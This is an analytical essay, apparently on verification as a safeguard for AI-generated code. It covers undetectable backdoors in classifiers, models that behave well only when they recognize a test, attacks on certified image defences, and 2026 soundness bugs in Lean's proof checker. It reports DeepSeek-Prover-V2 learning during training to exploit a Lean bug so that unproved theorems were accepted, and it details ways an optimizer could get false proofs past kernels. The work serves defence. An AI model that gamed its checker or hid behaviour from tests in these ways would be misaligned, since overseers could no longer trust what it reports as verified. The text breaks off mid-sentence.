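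A backdoor in their sense consists of two algorithms. One produces a classifier and a secret key. The other uses the key to turn any input into a nearby input that gets a different label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm, meaning one that runs in polynomial time, can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one. They prove two main results:

- **Testers who can only run the classifier.** Assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Then every training procedure has a backdoor that these testers can't detect.
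- **Testers who can also see every weight and all the training data.** Assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Then a method called random Fourier features, which trains one layer on top of a layer of random weights, has a backdoor that even these testers can't detect. For inputs with $d$ coordinates and any $\varepsilon > 0$, the backdoor needs to change only about $d^{\varepsilon}$ of them.

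The construction behind the first result uses digital signatures. The company adds a component that treats part of each input as a signature of the rest and overrides the classifier if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, no efficient search can find an input that triggers the override, even if the searcher has the code. But reading the code could reveal that the component exists. The second construction has no extra component to notice, because the company runs the agreed training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers.

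The signature trick would also work in ordinary software. A sorting routine could treat the last few items of a list as a signature of the others and return the list unsorted whenever the signature was valid. No feasible amount of testing would find such a list, but an attempt to prove that the output is always in order would fail. The validator for sorted lists would also catch the error the first time anyone triggered it.

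Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a roadblock to certifying robustness as well as to detecting backdoors. That seems right, but verification and testing fail differently. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored classifier as robust, because small changes to an input can flip its label. If the verifier regularly certified honest classifiers from the same training method, it would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. It must therefore fail to certify nearly all the honest ones too. A bank that relies on a sound verifier is thus left without a certificate. If it relied on tests instead, it would end up with a backdoored classifier that had passed them.

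The stronger theorem covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out. An extension to language models relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that remains impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) plants backdoors in modern networks, and these backdoors resisted the defences it tested, but it does not prove that they are undetectable to someone with full access.

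*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result in the tester's favour when an attacker can influence training only through the labels of examples. If training on those examples teaches the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognize triggers too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The defender must first obtain some triggers, which may be the hard part. Still, an attacker who wants cryptographic protection needs some other form of access, such as control of the weights or the random numbers.

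Two remedies don't require anyone to detect a backdoor. The company could prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on random numbers it didn't choose. Or the bank could average the classifier's output over random noise around each input, which neutralizes any backdoor that relies on input changes much smaller than the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that more noise reduces accuracy, and that a company that knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

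### Models that recognize tests

Fresh tests have another weakness when they are used on an AI model. The bound for fresh tests assumes that behaviour on the tests is a fair sample of behaviour in use, but the International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test will pass 3,000 recognizable tests even if it behaves badly in use.

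Testers can make tests more realistic, for instance by replaying real tasks. That gets harder for the behaviour that matters most, because nobody can give a model a real opportunity to disable a power grid as a test. Where a checker exists, checking each result avoids this problem, because every real use is then also a test.

### Image classifiers, tested and certified

Research on image classifiers lets us compare testing and proof directly, because people have used both against the same attack. In an example from Kohli and colleagues, changing each pixel by at most 0.0078, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, makes a classifier more than 99% confident that a sloth is a race car. A defence is supposed to prevent such errors for all changes up to some size.

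Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. None of the nine had certificates, but their designers argued that they resisted attackers with full access to the network. An attacker normally follows the gradient, the direction in which changing the image increases the classifier's error fastest. Seven of the defences made the gradient missing or misleading, which blocked the usual attacks but did not eliminate adversarial images. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that had no usable gradient with smooth approximations, and averaged over the random choices in defences that used them. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits the designers had set. The other two defences trained on adversarial images, and the better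 known of them kept 47% accuracy under attack.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of misleading gradients. Other researchers began to use the list as a sufficient test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues found that it misses some cases (*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, 2022).

The 2018 study left out two defences with provable claims, so its count doesn't measure how well certified defences would have done. One way to certify a defence is with interval bounds. A verifier starts with the range of values each pixel could take, then computes a range for each layer that contains every value the layer could produce, and possibly some it couldn't. If the correct label wins throughout the final range, no change within the pixel ranges can alter the classification. Another method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image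 and calculates a safe radius from how strongly the results agree.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, attacked both kinds without refuting any certificates. Their attack makes changes far larger than the certified bound but smooth enough to look natural, such as gently darkening regions of the picture. Against smoothing on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the more restricted version succeeded 98.5% of the time. The wrongly labelled images also got larger average certified radii than the originals, for example 0.65 against 0.47 at one noise level. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, their radii were smaller than the originals' at two of three noise levels. The certificates were true, since the classifier gave nearby images the same label, but they didn't show that the label was right, which is what users care about. *Et Tu Certifications*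 (2023) even used certificates to guide an attack, which reduced the median size of the change needed by more than 10%.

Certification has improved since those results. One of the best recent methods, in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), classifies 85.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and certifies 44.3% at a medium radius of 0.75 and 12.5% at a radius of 2. So proof still covers only a minority of images when the allowed changes are large. Certification can also require a lot of computation. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than the leading methods based on diffusion models but does not beat them on ImageNet.

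Researchers now usually report certified accuracy alongside accuracy under attack. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains, certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under attack. True robustness lies between the two. A stronger attack can only lower accuracy under attack, but it doesn't change certified accuracy as long as the verifier is sound.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that this last condition can fail. Verifiers typically prove bounds on what a network would output with exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision and order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An honestly trained network is unlikely to contain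 such a switch by accident, so the danger comes mainly from a person or process that designs the network to pass verification.

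## What does a proof deny to an optimizer?

In the selection formula, more search raises the risk of a bad result unless $h$, the share of bad programs among those that pass, is zero. Suppose a gate accepts a program only if it comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. If the proof rules are sound, no accepted program violates the specification, so $h$ is zero for every fault the specification rules out. The chance of such a fault is then $1-(1-0)^N = 0$ for any number of candidates $N$.

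### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument

Tegmark and Omohundro start from the claim that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. The part about falsehoods follows from how proofs work. In a sound logic, every step leads from true statements only to true statements, so a false statement has no valid proof, and a smarter system can't find one by searching better.

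A proof guarantees that a failure is impossible only if its mathematical description of the system is accurate. A controller proven never to overheat a tank can still overheat the real tank if the description is wrong. For this reason, Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs to the hardware. They mention an attack on a chip in which a rare instruction charges a hidden capacitor that eventually opens a backdoor.

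Their next premise is that checking a proof takes little computation. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one can take an enormous search, but the time to check one grows only in proportion to its length. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a checker written in 300 lines of Python. People with a simple, reliable machine can therefore check the work of a system far more capable than they are.

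The last premise is that a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. Proofs differ most from tests in this respect, because a test's value depends on how many failed attempts the generating system discarded first. A proof that a hostile system found on its billionth attempt is as good as one from a careful mathematician. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that people can use proofs from an AI system without establishing that it is aligned. They would let AI write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker".

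They also argue the converse, that if a system has no proof of safety, malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit its vulnerabilities. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Even the largest computer has finitely many states, so they reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.

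If a fixed machine with finitely many states has no proof of safety, then some sequence of inputs leads to an unsafe state. Showing this doesn't require Gödel, because if no such sequence exists, a complete list of the reachable states proves the machine safe. But a single kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, about $10^{2466}$, so in general nobody could write the list down. In practice people learn only that nobody has found a proof, and the system may still be perfectly safe. Inferring faults from a missing proof is therefore useful only as an empirical claim that complex software without a known proof nearly always has exploitable faults.

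### Proof-carrying code

A design for getting proofs from untrusted producers has existed since the 1990s. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) considered programs that users want to run inside an operating system's kernel, the core that controls the machine. One example is a packet filter, which selects the incoming network packets an application receives. A faulty filter could corrupt anything in memory. The kernel could check every memory access while the filter runs, but that is slow. It could instead accept only code with a trusted signature, but signed code can still be unsafe.

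Necula and Lee called their alternative proof-carrying code. It works like this:

1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. The policy contains a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement, the safety predicate, whose truth guarantees that the program is safe. It also contains the axioms that a proof may use and a precondition, which is what the kernel promises whenever it calls the program.
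2. The producer writes a program, computes its safety predicate, proves the predicate and sends the program and proof together.
3. The kernel computes the safety predicate again from the code it received.
4. The kernel checks that the proof establishes exactly this predicate. If it does, the program runs with no further checks. Otherwise the kernel refuses it.

In one of their examples, the kernel keeps two words of memory for each user process, a tag at address $a$ and a data word at $a+8$. The process may read both, but it may write to the data word only if the tag isn't zero. These permissions are the precondition. A producer submits a seven-instruction program that adds one to the data word when writing is allowed. The procedure goes through the program backwards and collects what each instruction needs:

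| Instruction, from last to first | What must be true before it runs |
|---|---|
| Return | Nothing |
| Write the new value to $a+8$ | $a+8$ is writable |
| Skip the write if the tag is 0 | If the tag isn't 0, $a+8$ is writable |
| Add 1 to the value | Same as above |
| Read the tag from $a$ | Same as above, and $a$ is readable |
| Read the data word from $a+8$ | Same as above, and $a+8$ is readable |
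| Compute the address $a+8$ | Same as above |

The safety predicate is that the precondition implies the last row:

$$\text{Pre} \Rightarrow \text{readable}(a) \wedge \text{readable}(a+8) \wedge (\text{tag} \neq 0 \Rightarrow \text{writable}(a+8))$$

The proof is short because the precondition grants all three permissions. If the producer deletes the skip instruction so that the program always writes, the final clause becomes simply $\text{writable}(a+8)$. The precondition doesn't grant that when the tag is zero, so the new predicate is false and has no proof, no matter how many attempts the producer submits.

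Tampering with the package doesn't help either, because any change is detectable or harmless. Changing the code normally changes its safety predicate, so the old proof no longer fits. A changed proof either fails the check or still proves the predicate. If someone changes both so that the check succeeds, the new program also satisfies the policy.

Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C. It checked each of four packet filters in 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, while their admittedly primitive theorem prover typically took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof. Once accepted, the filters ran about ten times faster than filters that the kernel interpreted and checked at run time. The policy covered only memory safety and termination, so a filter that discarded the wrong packets could still have passed.

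### The undecidability objection

A common objection is that verifying programs is impossible in general. According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. In the case of safety, we can turn any program $M$ into a new one that runs $M$ harmlessly and then, if $M$ ever stops, does something forbidden. The new program is safe exactly when $M$ never stops, so an algorithm that could decide safety for every program could also decide whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

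With proof-carrying code, the kernel only has to check whether a particular string is a proof of a particular statement, which takes milliseconds. It doesn't need an algorithm that can decide whether any given program is correct. The generating system has to find the proof, and if it fails, the gate rejects its program, even if the program is correct. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, by Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, describes the advantage of proof as "sound acceptance, not complete decision".

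Because safety is undecidable, the gate must refuse some safe programs, however capable the generating system is. If every safe program had a proof, anyone could decide whether a program is safe by running two searches side by side. One would run the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer, looking for a violation, and the other would go through all possible proofs, looking for one that shows the program is safe. One search would eventually succeed. That would make safety decidable, which it isn't. So under any fixed set of sound axioms, some safe programs have no proof.

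The producer can often avoid a difficult proof by changing the program. Suppose a program would do something forbidden only if some unproved conjecture about whole numbers were false. The producer can add a check that stops the program just before the forbidden step, which makes safety easy to prove. Necula and Lee suggest adding run-time checks like this when a proof is too hard. The checks slow the program somewhat, though none of their own examples needed any. The method works well for memory accesses, which a program can check one at a time, but it helps less with a plan whose harm would appear only months later.

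Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no verifier for AGI can have all three of these properties:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies an unsafe system.
- **Completeness:** it certifies every safe system.
- **Tractability:** it finishes in a reasonable time.

Proof-carrying code gives up completeness, so this result doesn't rule it out. Gumbau Mezquita discusses it as a containment strategy, though it would prevent the AI from taking safe actions whose proofs exceed the allowed complexity. He also accepts that exhaustive search can decide safety for one fixed, finite system.

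Gumbau Mezquita's stronger claim concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But one of the theorem's conditions is that rewriting turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. That condition no longer holds if a gate that the system can't alter requires a proof that each new version is safe before it runs. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the system would have to stop and wait each time, and that repeated certification isn't guaranteed to be correct in general. The delay is a real drawback, but the second objection seems weaker, because a fixed, sound checker is as reliable on the thousandth version as on the first.

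Another theorem in the paper supports the case for proof more than it weakens it. Suppose a verifier judges systems by their behaviour on finitely many inputs and passes any system that behaves correctly on them. Then some system will pass and still behave badly on other inputs, as the lookup table did in the sorting example. Gumbau Mezquita applies the theorem to practical verifiers in general, arguing that an algorithm can inspect only a finite part of a system's behaviour. But a proof checker reads the program and the proof instead of sampling behaviour, and these are both finite even when the proof covers infinitely many inputs.

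### How much would a gate refuse?

Amrollahi and colleagues measured how often two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, could produce proofs. The models wrote small functions for two benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench, whose tasks come with formal specifications in Lean. When a function passed its tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct. If those failed, the model had up to 50 more to prove that the function violated the specification.

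| Model and benchmark | Passed the tests | Proved correct | Proved wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Verina | 142 | 29 | 0 | 113 (80%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, VeriBench | 60 | 1 | 0 | 59 (98%) |
| GPT-5.1, Verina | 136 | 35 | 0 | 101 (74%) |
| GPT-5.1, VeriBench | 44 | 1 | 0 | 43 (98%) |

Requiring proofs would have excluded between 74% and 98% of the functions that passed their tests. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of these were probably correct, so the requirement would mainly have excluded correct functions. For programs this small, the lack of a proof seems to have been very weak evidence of a fault.

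The figures are a poor guide to what systems can prove in late 2026. The GPT-5.1 version dates from November 2025, and the experiment limited each reply to 4,096 tokens, a few thousand words at most. By contrast, the AI agents in de Moura's experiment proved a central property of a whole compression library. Amrollahi and colleagues agree that a stronger prover would fail less often on these tasks, but they expect more failures on software with many files or with parts that run at the same time.

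A more capable generating system should also have fewer of its good programs rejected, because it can prove more of them correct. So, to the extent that the specification captures what we want, extra search only gets more good programs accepted.

The same paper has evidence of what specifications can catch. Amrollahi and colleagues took six bugs from SWE-Bench, a benchmark built from real software repositories. The projects' own tests had missed all six. One bug was in SymPy, a mathematics library, in a function that should list the derangements of a sequence, which are the rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. The code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the sequence instead of the sequence itself, which makes no difference if the sequence is already sorted. But given [1, 0], the function accepts [1, 0] as a derangement because it differs in every position from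 the sorted copy, [0, 1].

The specification requires every candidate the function accepts to differ from the original sequence in every position. The corrected code provably satisfies it, and [1, 0] is a counterexample for the faulty code. Three of the six specifications took 28 lines or fewer. However, Amrollahi and colleagues wrote them from reports of bugs already found, and chose the six from about twenty attempts. The cases show that a short specification can exclude bugs like these, but not that a programmer would have thought to write it before the bug was found.

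A strict gate would have a much larger downside if it applied to neural networks themselves. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful proof-carrying systems generally won't be neural networks, because the inner workings of a language model look too messy to verify. They would use networks to discover algorithms and then have AI turn those algorithms into ordinary code with proofs. They expect no loss of performance, because they think a network's advantage is in learning an algorithm, not running it. But they concede that a system may have to reach the level of AGI before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, which some researchers would consider too late. They also suggest having a second AI extract the algorithms from the network. Until one of these approaches works, a network can still propose individual actions with a proof for each, and the gate would refuse any action the network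 can't prove safe.

### What happened when people attacked verified software?

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack in April 2026 on lean-zip, the compression library from de Moura's experiment. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested ten ordinary compilers and CompCert, a compiler with a proof that covers most of its stages. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers.

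| Target | Effort | Faults in the verified core | Faults elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | 105.8 million fuzzing runs | No memory faults | 1 in Lean's runtime, 1 in an unverified archive parser |
| CompCert | About six years of processor time | None in the optimization stages | 6 in the unverified front end, 2 from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor, and a few crashes |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | More than eight months | None in the protocols | 11 in code that connects the verified parts to the network and disk, 2 in specifications, 3 in verification tools |

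In the lean-zip attack, Claude searched for bugs by running 16 fuzzers at once and writing 48 files modelled on known attacks. The attacker had first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up on learning that the code was verified. Claude found an arithmetic overflow in the runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the amount of memory that a program requests for a byte array. If a 156-byte archive lists its contents as $2^{64}-1$ bytes long, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read far more than that into them. Claude also found a fault in the parser, which requested as much memory as the archive listed without comparing that amount with the size of the file, so a tiny archive could crash the program.

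The clean result for the verified code is weaker evidence for proof than it looks. Lean's language rules already prevent most memory errors, and even the parser, which had no theorems, had no memory corruption of its own. Also, the reported faults were crashes and memory errors, whereas the main theorem is about whether decompression restores the original data.

The compiler study is better evidence because it has a comparison group. Yang and colleagues wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, each with only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers and looked for outputs that differed from the majority. They reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point. Of the 79 bugs in GCC, a widely used compiler, 49 were in the middle stages that optimize a program. CompCert had none there, although the researchers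 had tuned Csmith to test those stages hardest.

CompCert's wrong-code bugs came from places that the proof didn't cover. The front end, for instance, mishandled a comparison involving a negative number, so the program returned 0 instead of 1. The model of the PowerPC omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert produced instructions that the processor couldn't represent, which the next tool in the chain caught. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs partly by extending the proof to more of the front end.

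This is also good evidence for the empirical form of Omohundro's converse, at least for software as complex as a compiler. All ten compilers without proofs had serious faults, and people were using several of the compilers in the study for safety-critical equipment. But Csmith generated its programs at random and didn't adapt to CompCert, so it was a weaker test than a capable attacker would be.

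Fonseca and colleagues worked more like attackers, reading the code for assumptions that might fail and building tests to break them. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could let a user see a reply but not the message it answered. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command in the text of a request and make the server return wrong values. Fonseca and colleagues also looked specifically for errors in the protocols and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs had many.

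The faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the trusted base. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit aimed at those parts, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The three systems were research prototypes, so the number of bugs matters less than their location.

The attackers in these studies took finished software and looked for inputs or conditions that would break it. The people who wrote the code had not been trying to get a fault past the proof. A generating system chooses both the program and the proof, so it could also exploit two of the faults that Fonseca and colleagues found in IronFleet's verification tools. One was caused by incompatible libraries, and the other occurred when the operating system sent the tool a signal. Either could make the tool report an incorrect program as verified. Such a fault is more useful to an optimizer than any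 of the others, because it makes $h$ positive again for every property the tool checks.

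## Can an optimizer defeat the proof checker?

The coverage argument assumes that no amount of search produces a valid proof of a false statement. That is true of a sound logic, but a gate uses a program to implement the logic, and programs have bugs. In July and August 2026, people working with AI models reported at least five ways to make Lean's checker accept a false statement.

### From source text to kernel

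Lean checks a theorem in four steps:

1. A parser reads the source text, using whatever notation the file and its imports define.
2. The elaborator, a much larger program, fills in the formal detail. Most proofs consist of tactics, which are small programs that build pieces of a proof, and the elaborator runs them.
3. The result is a proof term, one long expression that contains every step. Lean's logic treats a statement as a type, in the way that "whole number" is a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type.
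4. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. If they match, later proofs may use the theorem.

A buggy tactic does no harm, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. But users can write their own tactics and notation, and Lean runs this code while it reads the file. The code can write to the disk or change what a symbol means. In the forum thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a Lean user redefined the square-root function to return its input unchanged and then "proved" that √2 = 2. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, because the statement looked false but was true under the new definition.

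A fault in the kernel is more serious, because a single accepted contradiction makes every statement provable. Suppose the kernel has accepted both $A$ and not-$A$, and take any statement $B$. Since $A$ holds, "$A$ or $B$" holds. Not-$A$ rules out $A$, so $B$ must hold. Lean has a built-in statement called False, which should have no proof, and a rule that turns a proof of False into a proof of anything else. A fault that lets someone prove False is a soundness bug, and a generating system that can exploit one can produce an accepted proof that any program meets any specification.

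Von Hippel and Dougherty argued in January 2026 that *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*. An AI system can add an axiom that makes the proof easy but useless for its purpose. It can use a backdoor, such as the "trust me" setting in the proof assistant ACL2, which they used to prove that 1 + 1 = 3. It can also exploit a soundness bug. The public bug tracker of Agda, another proof assistant, listed 83 proofs of False at the time, nine of them unresolved. One commenter replied that Lean's weaknesses came from a lack of effort, not fundamental difficulty, and that its kernel had no known holes. Two holes in the kernel had become known by the end of July.

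### The faults of 2026

On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, an attacker could exploit it only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the bug added little danger.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Nobody had refuted it. Lean accepted Kumar's proof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False and reported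 it, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

De Moura's postmortem, which the forum user skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the result to two unrelated faults. Lean's official kernel skipped a check on part of certain data-type definitions. Bailey's kernel, nanoda, made that check but lacked a different one, and the proof exploited both omissions. Nanoda's fault was fixed a week before Lean's was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

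In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more routes to a proof of False, found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* describes them:

- **An equality test that depended on history.** The kernel stored earlier answers in a way that could change later ones. An OpenAI agent turned this into two distinct exploits.
- **A missing check on propositions.** The kernel could misjudge whether an expression was a statement, and so skip a safeguard.
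- **Memory corruption in the runtime.** A counter could overflow on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. (The overflow that Claude found while attacking lean-zip was in the runtime too.)

None of these was a flaw in Lean's logic. The stored answers and the counter make the kernel fast and manage its memory. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* adds that all three faults need deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for people who check their own work. Like the function that fails on a single 64-bit value, they would almost never affect an honest user.

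*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, reports a different kind of fault. Lean can settle a calculation by running compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel work through it. While trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, Trail of Bits found a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. For certain extreme inputs, the definition gave an empty text and the compiled code gave the whole original. Combining the two results gives a "proof" that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be derived from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

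The kernel worked correctly here. A proof that relies on compiled code carries an extra axiom, which in effect states that the compiler's answer is correct. Anyone who lists the proof's axioms will see it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that accepting this axiom enlarges the trusted base from a small kernel to the entire compiler, and that compiler bugs had led to proofs of False before.

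Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz affair, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as well as Lean. People with strong AI models can now find such bugs faster. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that this explains why the faults in Lean and nanoda came to light within a week of each other.

### Did a model exploit Lean during training?

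Hulin, Kumar, Selsam and Trail of Bits all published or reported their findings. But if a model learned to exploit a checker because training rewarded doing so, nobody would have asked it to look for flaws, and nothing would prompt it to report them.

The best-documented case involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a system that the Chinese company DeepSeek built to write Lean proofs, in versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, each proof received a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025). The small model solved 13 problems from the Putnam, a US university competition, that the large one could not. It often used functions about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* presents this result under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

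Lean users soon noticed that the two sample proofs in the paper proved almost nothing. Each contained a command for searching Lean's library while writing a proof. If the search fails, the command leaves a placeholder for the missing step, and Lean normally warns about it. In the older version of Lean that DeepSeek used, the command could suppress this warning when used with certain types, and the cardinal functions supplied such a type. Lean then reported no error and never passed the theorem to the kernel.

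In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) counted at least three such proofs and stressed that the bug was in Lean's front end. Listing the axioms behind each theorem would have exposed the bad proofs, because Lean would have found no theorem of that name. Rechecking the stored proofs with the kernel would not have been enough by itself, because Lean had never stored the bad ones.

There is good circumstantial evidence that training produced the trick. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the system, had never seen that version use the search command. Thomas Zhu, a Lean user who investigated the bug, at first thought the combination was a coincidence but dropped that view after seeing what the cardinal functions did. DeepSeek acknowledged in its revised paper that the small model had used the bug to pass several Putnam problems, and said the large one did not show this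 behaviour. That may be too generous to the large model, because one of the bad proofs came from a different set of published solutions and, according to Jiang's thread, the large model's score on those problems fell by one in the revision.

The effect on DeepSeek's main results was small. The large model's 49 Putnam proofs all passed a stricter checker called SafeVerify, and 47 still counted after the benchmark's maintainer corrected two faulty problem statements. Rute wondered why the models hadn't used the trick everywhere, since it could "solve" any problem. Another user guessed that training hadn't gone on long enough for the trick to become the models' main method. If so, more training against the same check would have raised the system's score while making it worse at proving theorems.

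*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) later found that the small model had exploited the same bug in another Putnam problem. That proof tries ordinary tactics first and uses the search command only if they fail, much as Gui's coding agents cheated mostly on the hardest problems. *LeanTree* (2025), a tool for automated proof search, now bans the command by default. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends that developers use the strictest available check in the training reward itself, which seems better because banning one command stops only one exploit.

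The DeepSeek case doesn't show a model defeating a kernel, and no public evidence shows that any model has learned to do so in training. Von Hippel has raised the possibility that OpenAI's models came across some of the August faults while gaming a reward, but Lean's release notes credit their discovery to "AI adversarial testing". Still, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 found a bug that Lean's users had apparently overlooked, and it is far weaker than the systems of late 2026.

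### How to check a hostile proof

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones. In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, an honest proof may contain mistakes, but its author is trying to produce a valid one. Malicious code goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and the manual puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this class. It then describes a series of increasingly strict checks:

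| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Two check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of the statement, as the file and its imports define it |
| List of axioms | Reveals missing steps in earlier results, and any axioms beyond Lean's standard three |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches code that slipped in an unchecked theorem |
| Comparator | Keeps hostile code away from the checking and confirms that the theorem is the one requested |

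Lean's developers built Comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions, in which entrants have an incentive to cheat. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the person who wants the proof writes the statement in their own file, called the challenge. Comparator builds the submitted solution inside a sandbox, which limits what its code can do to the rest of the machine, and exports the result as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that every definition behind the statement is the same in the challenge and the solution, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Then it checks the exported proof with the kernel and, if the user wants, with nanoda too.

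This procedure blocks the redefined square root, because the definitions would differ. It blocks the Trail of Bits proof, because the extra axiom isn't on the usual list, and it would have blocked DeepSeek's bad proofs, because the theorem was missing. It also blocks the fault Hulin found, because the solution's code never runs alongside the kernel that makes the decision. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* confirms that Kumar's exploit worked even with Comparator. The exploit was in the exported proof, and a sandbox can't help if the kernel wrongly accepts the data that comes out of it. The Lean Language Reference recommends a second kernel against such faults.

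### Do independent kernels fail independently?

With nanoda switched on, Comparator no longer has to assume that the official kernel is correct, only that at least one of the two is. The four faults that didn't depend on running code beside the kernel, or on compiled code, show how much this helps:

| Fault in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped check in data-type definitions | Made the check, but an older version had another fault that the same proof exploited | Same fault |
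| Equality test that depended on history | Caught both exploits | No result reported |
| Missing check on propositions | Same fault | Probably free of the fault |
| Memory corruption | Unaffected | Written in Lean, so it uses the same runtime |

Lean4lean is a third kernel, written in Lean itself. It had the data-type fault because its developers had ported that part from the official kernel. Nanoda has separate code but still accepted the false proof that exploited the missing check on propositions. So the faults are not independent. One reason may be that nobody has written down Lean's full rules in mathematical form, so in hard cases people who build a new kernel have to look at what the official one accepts.

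Using two kernels gives less protection than it seems to, even if their faults are unrelated. If each kernel independently and wrongly accepted one random proof in a thousand, both would accept only one in a million, but an optimizer doesn't submit random proofs. Kumar's proof combined an exploit for each kernel, so the two faults only had to exist at the same time.

For illustration, let $q$ be the chance that a given kernel currently has a fault of its own that the generating system can exploit, and let $c$ be the chance that all the kernels share one. In the worst case, the system can always combine its exploits in a single proof. With $k$ kernels, it then gets a false proof past all of them with probability

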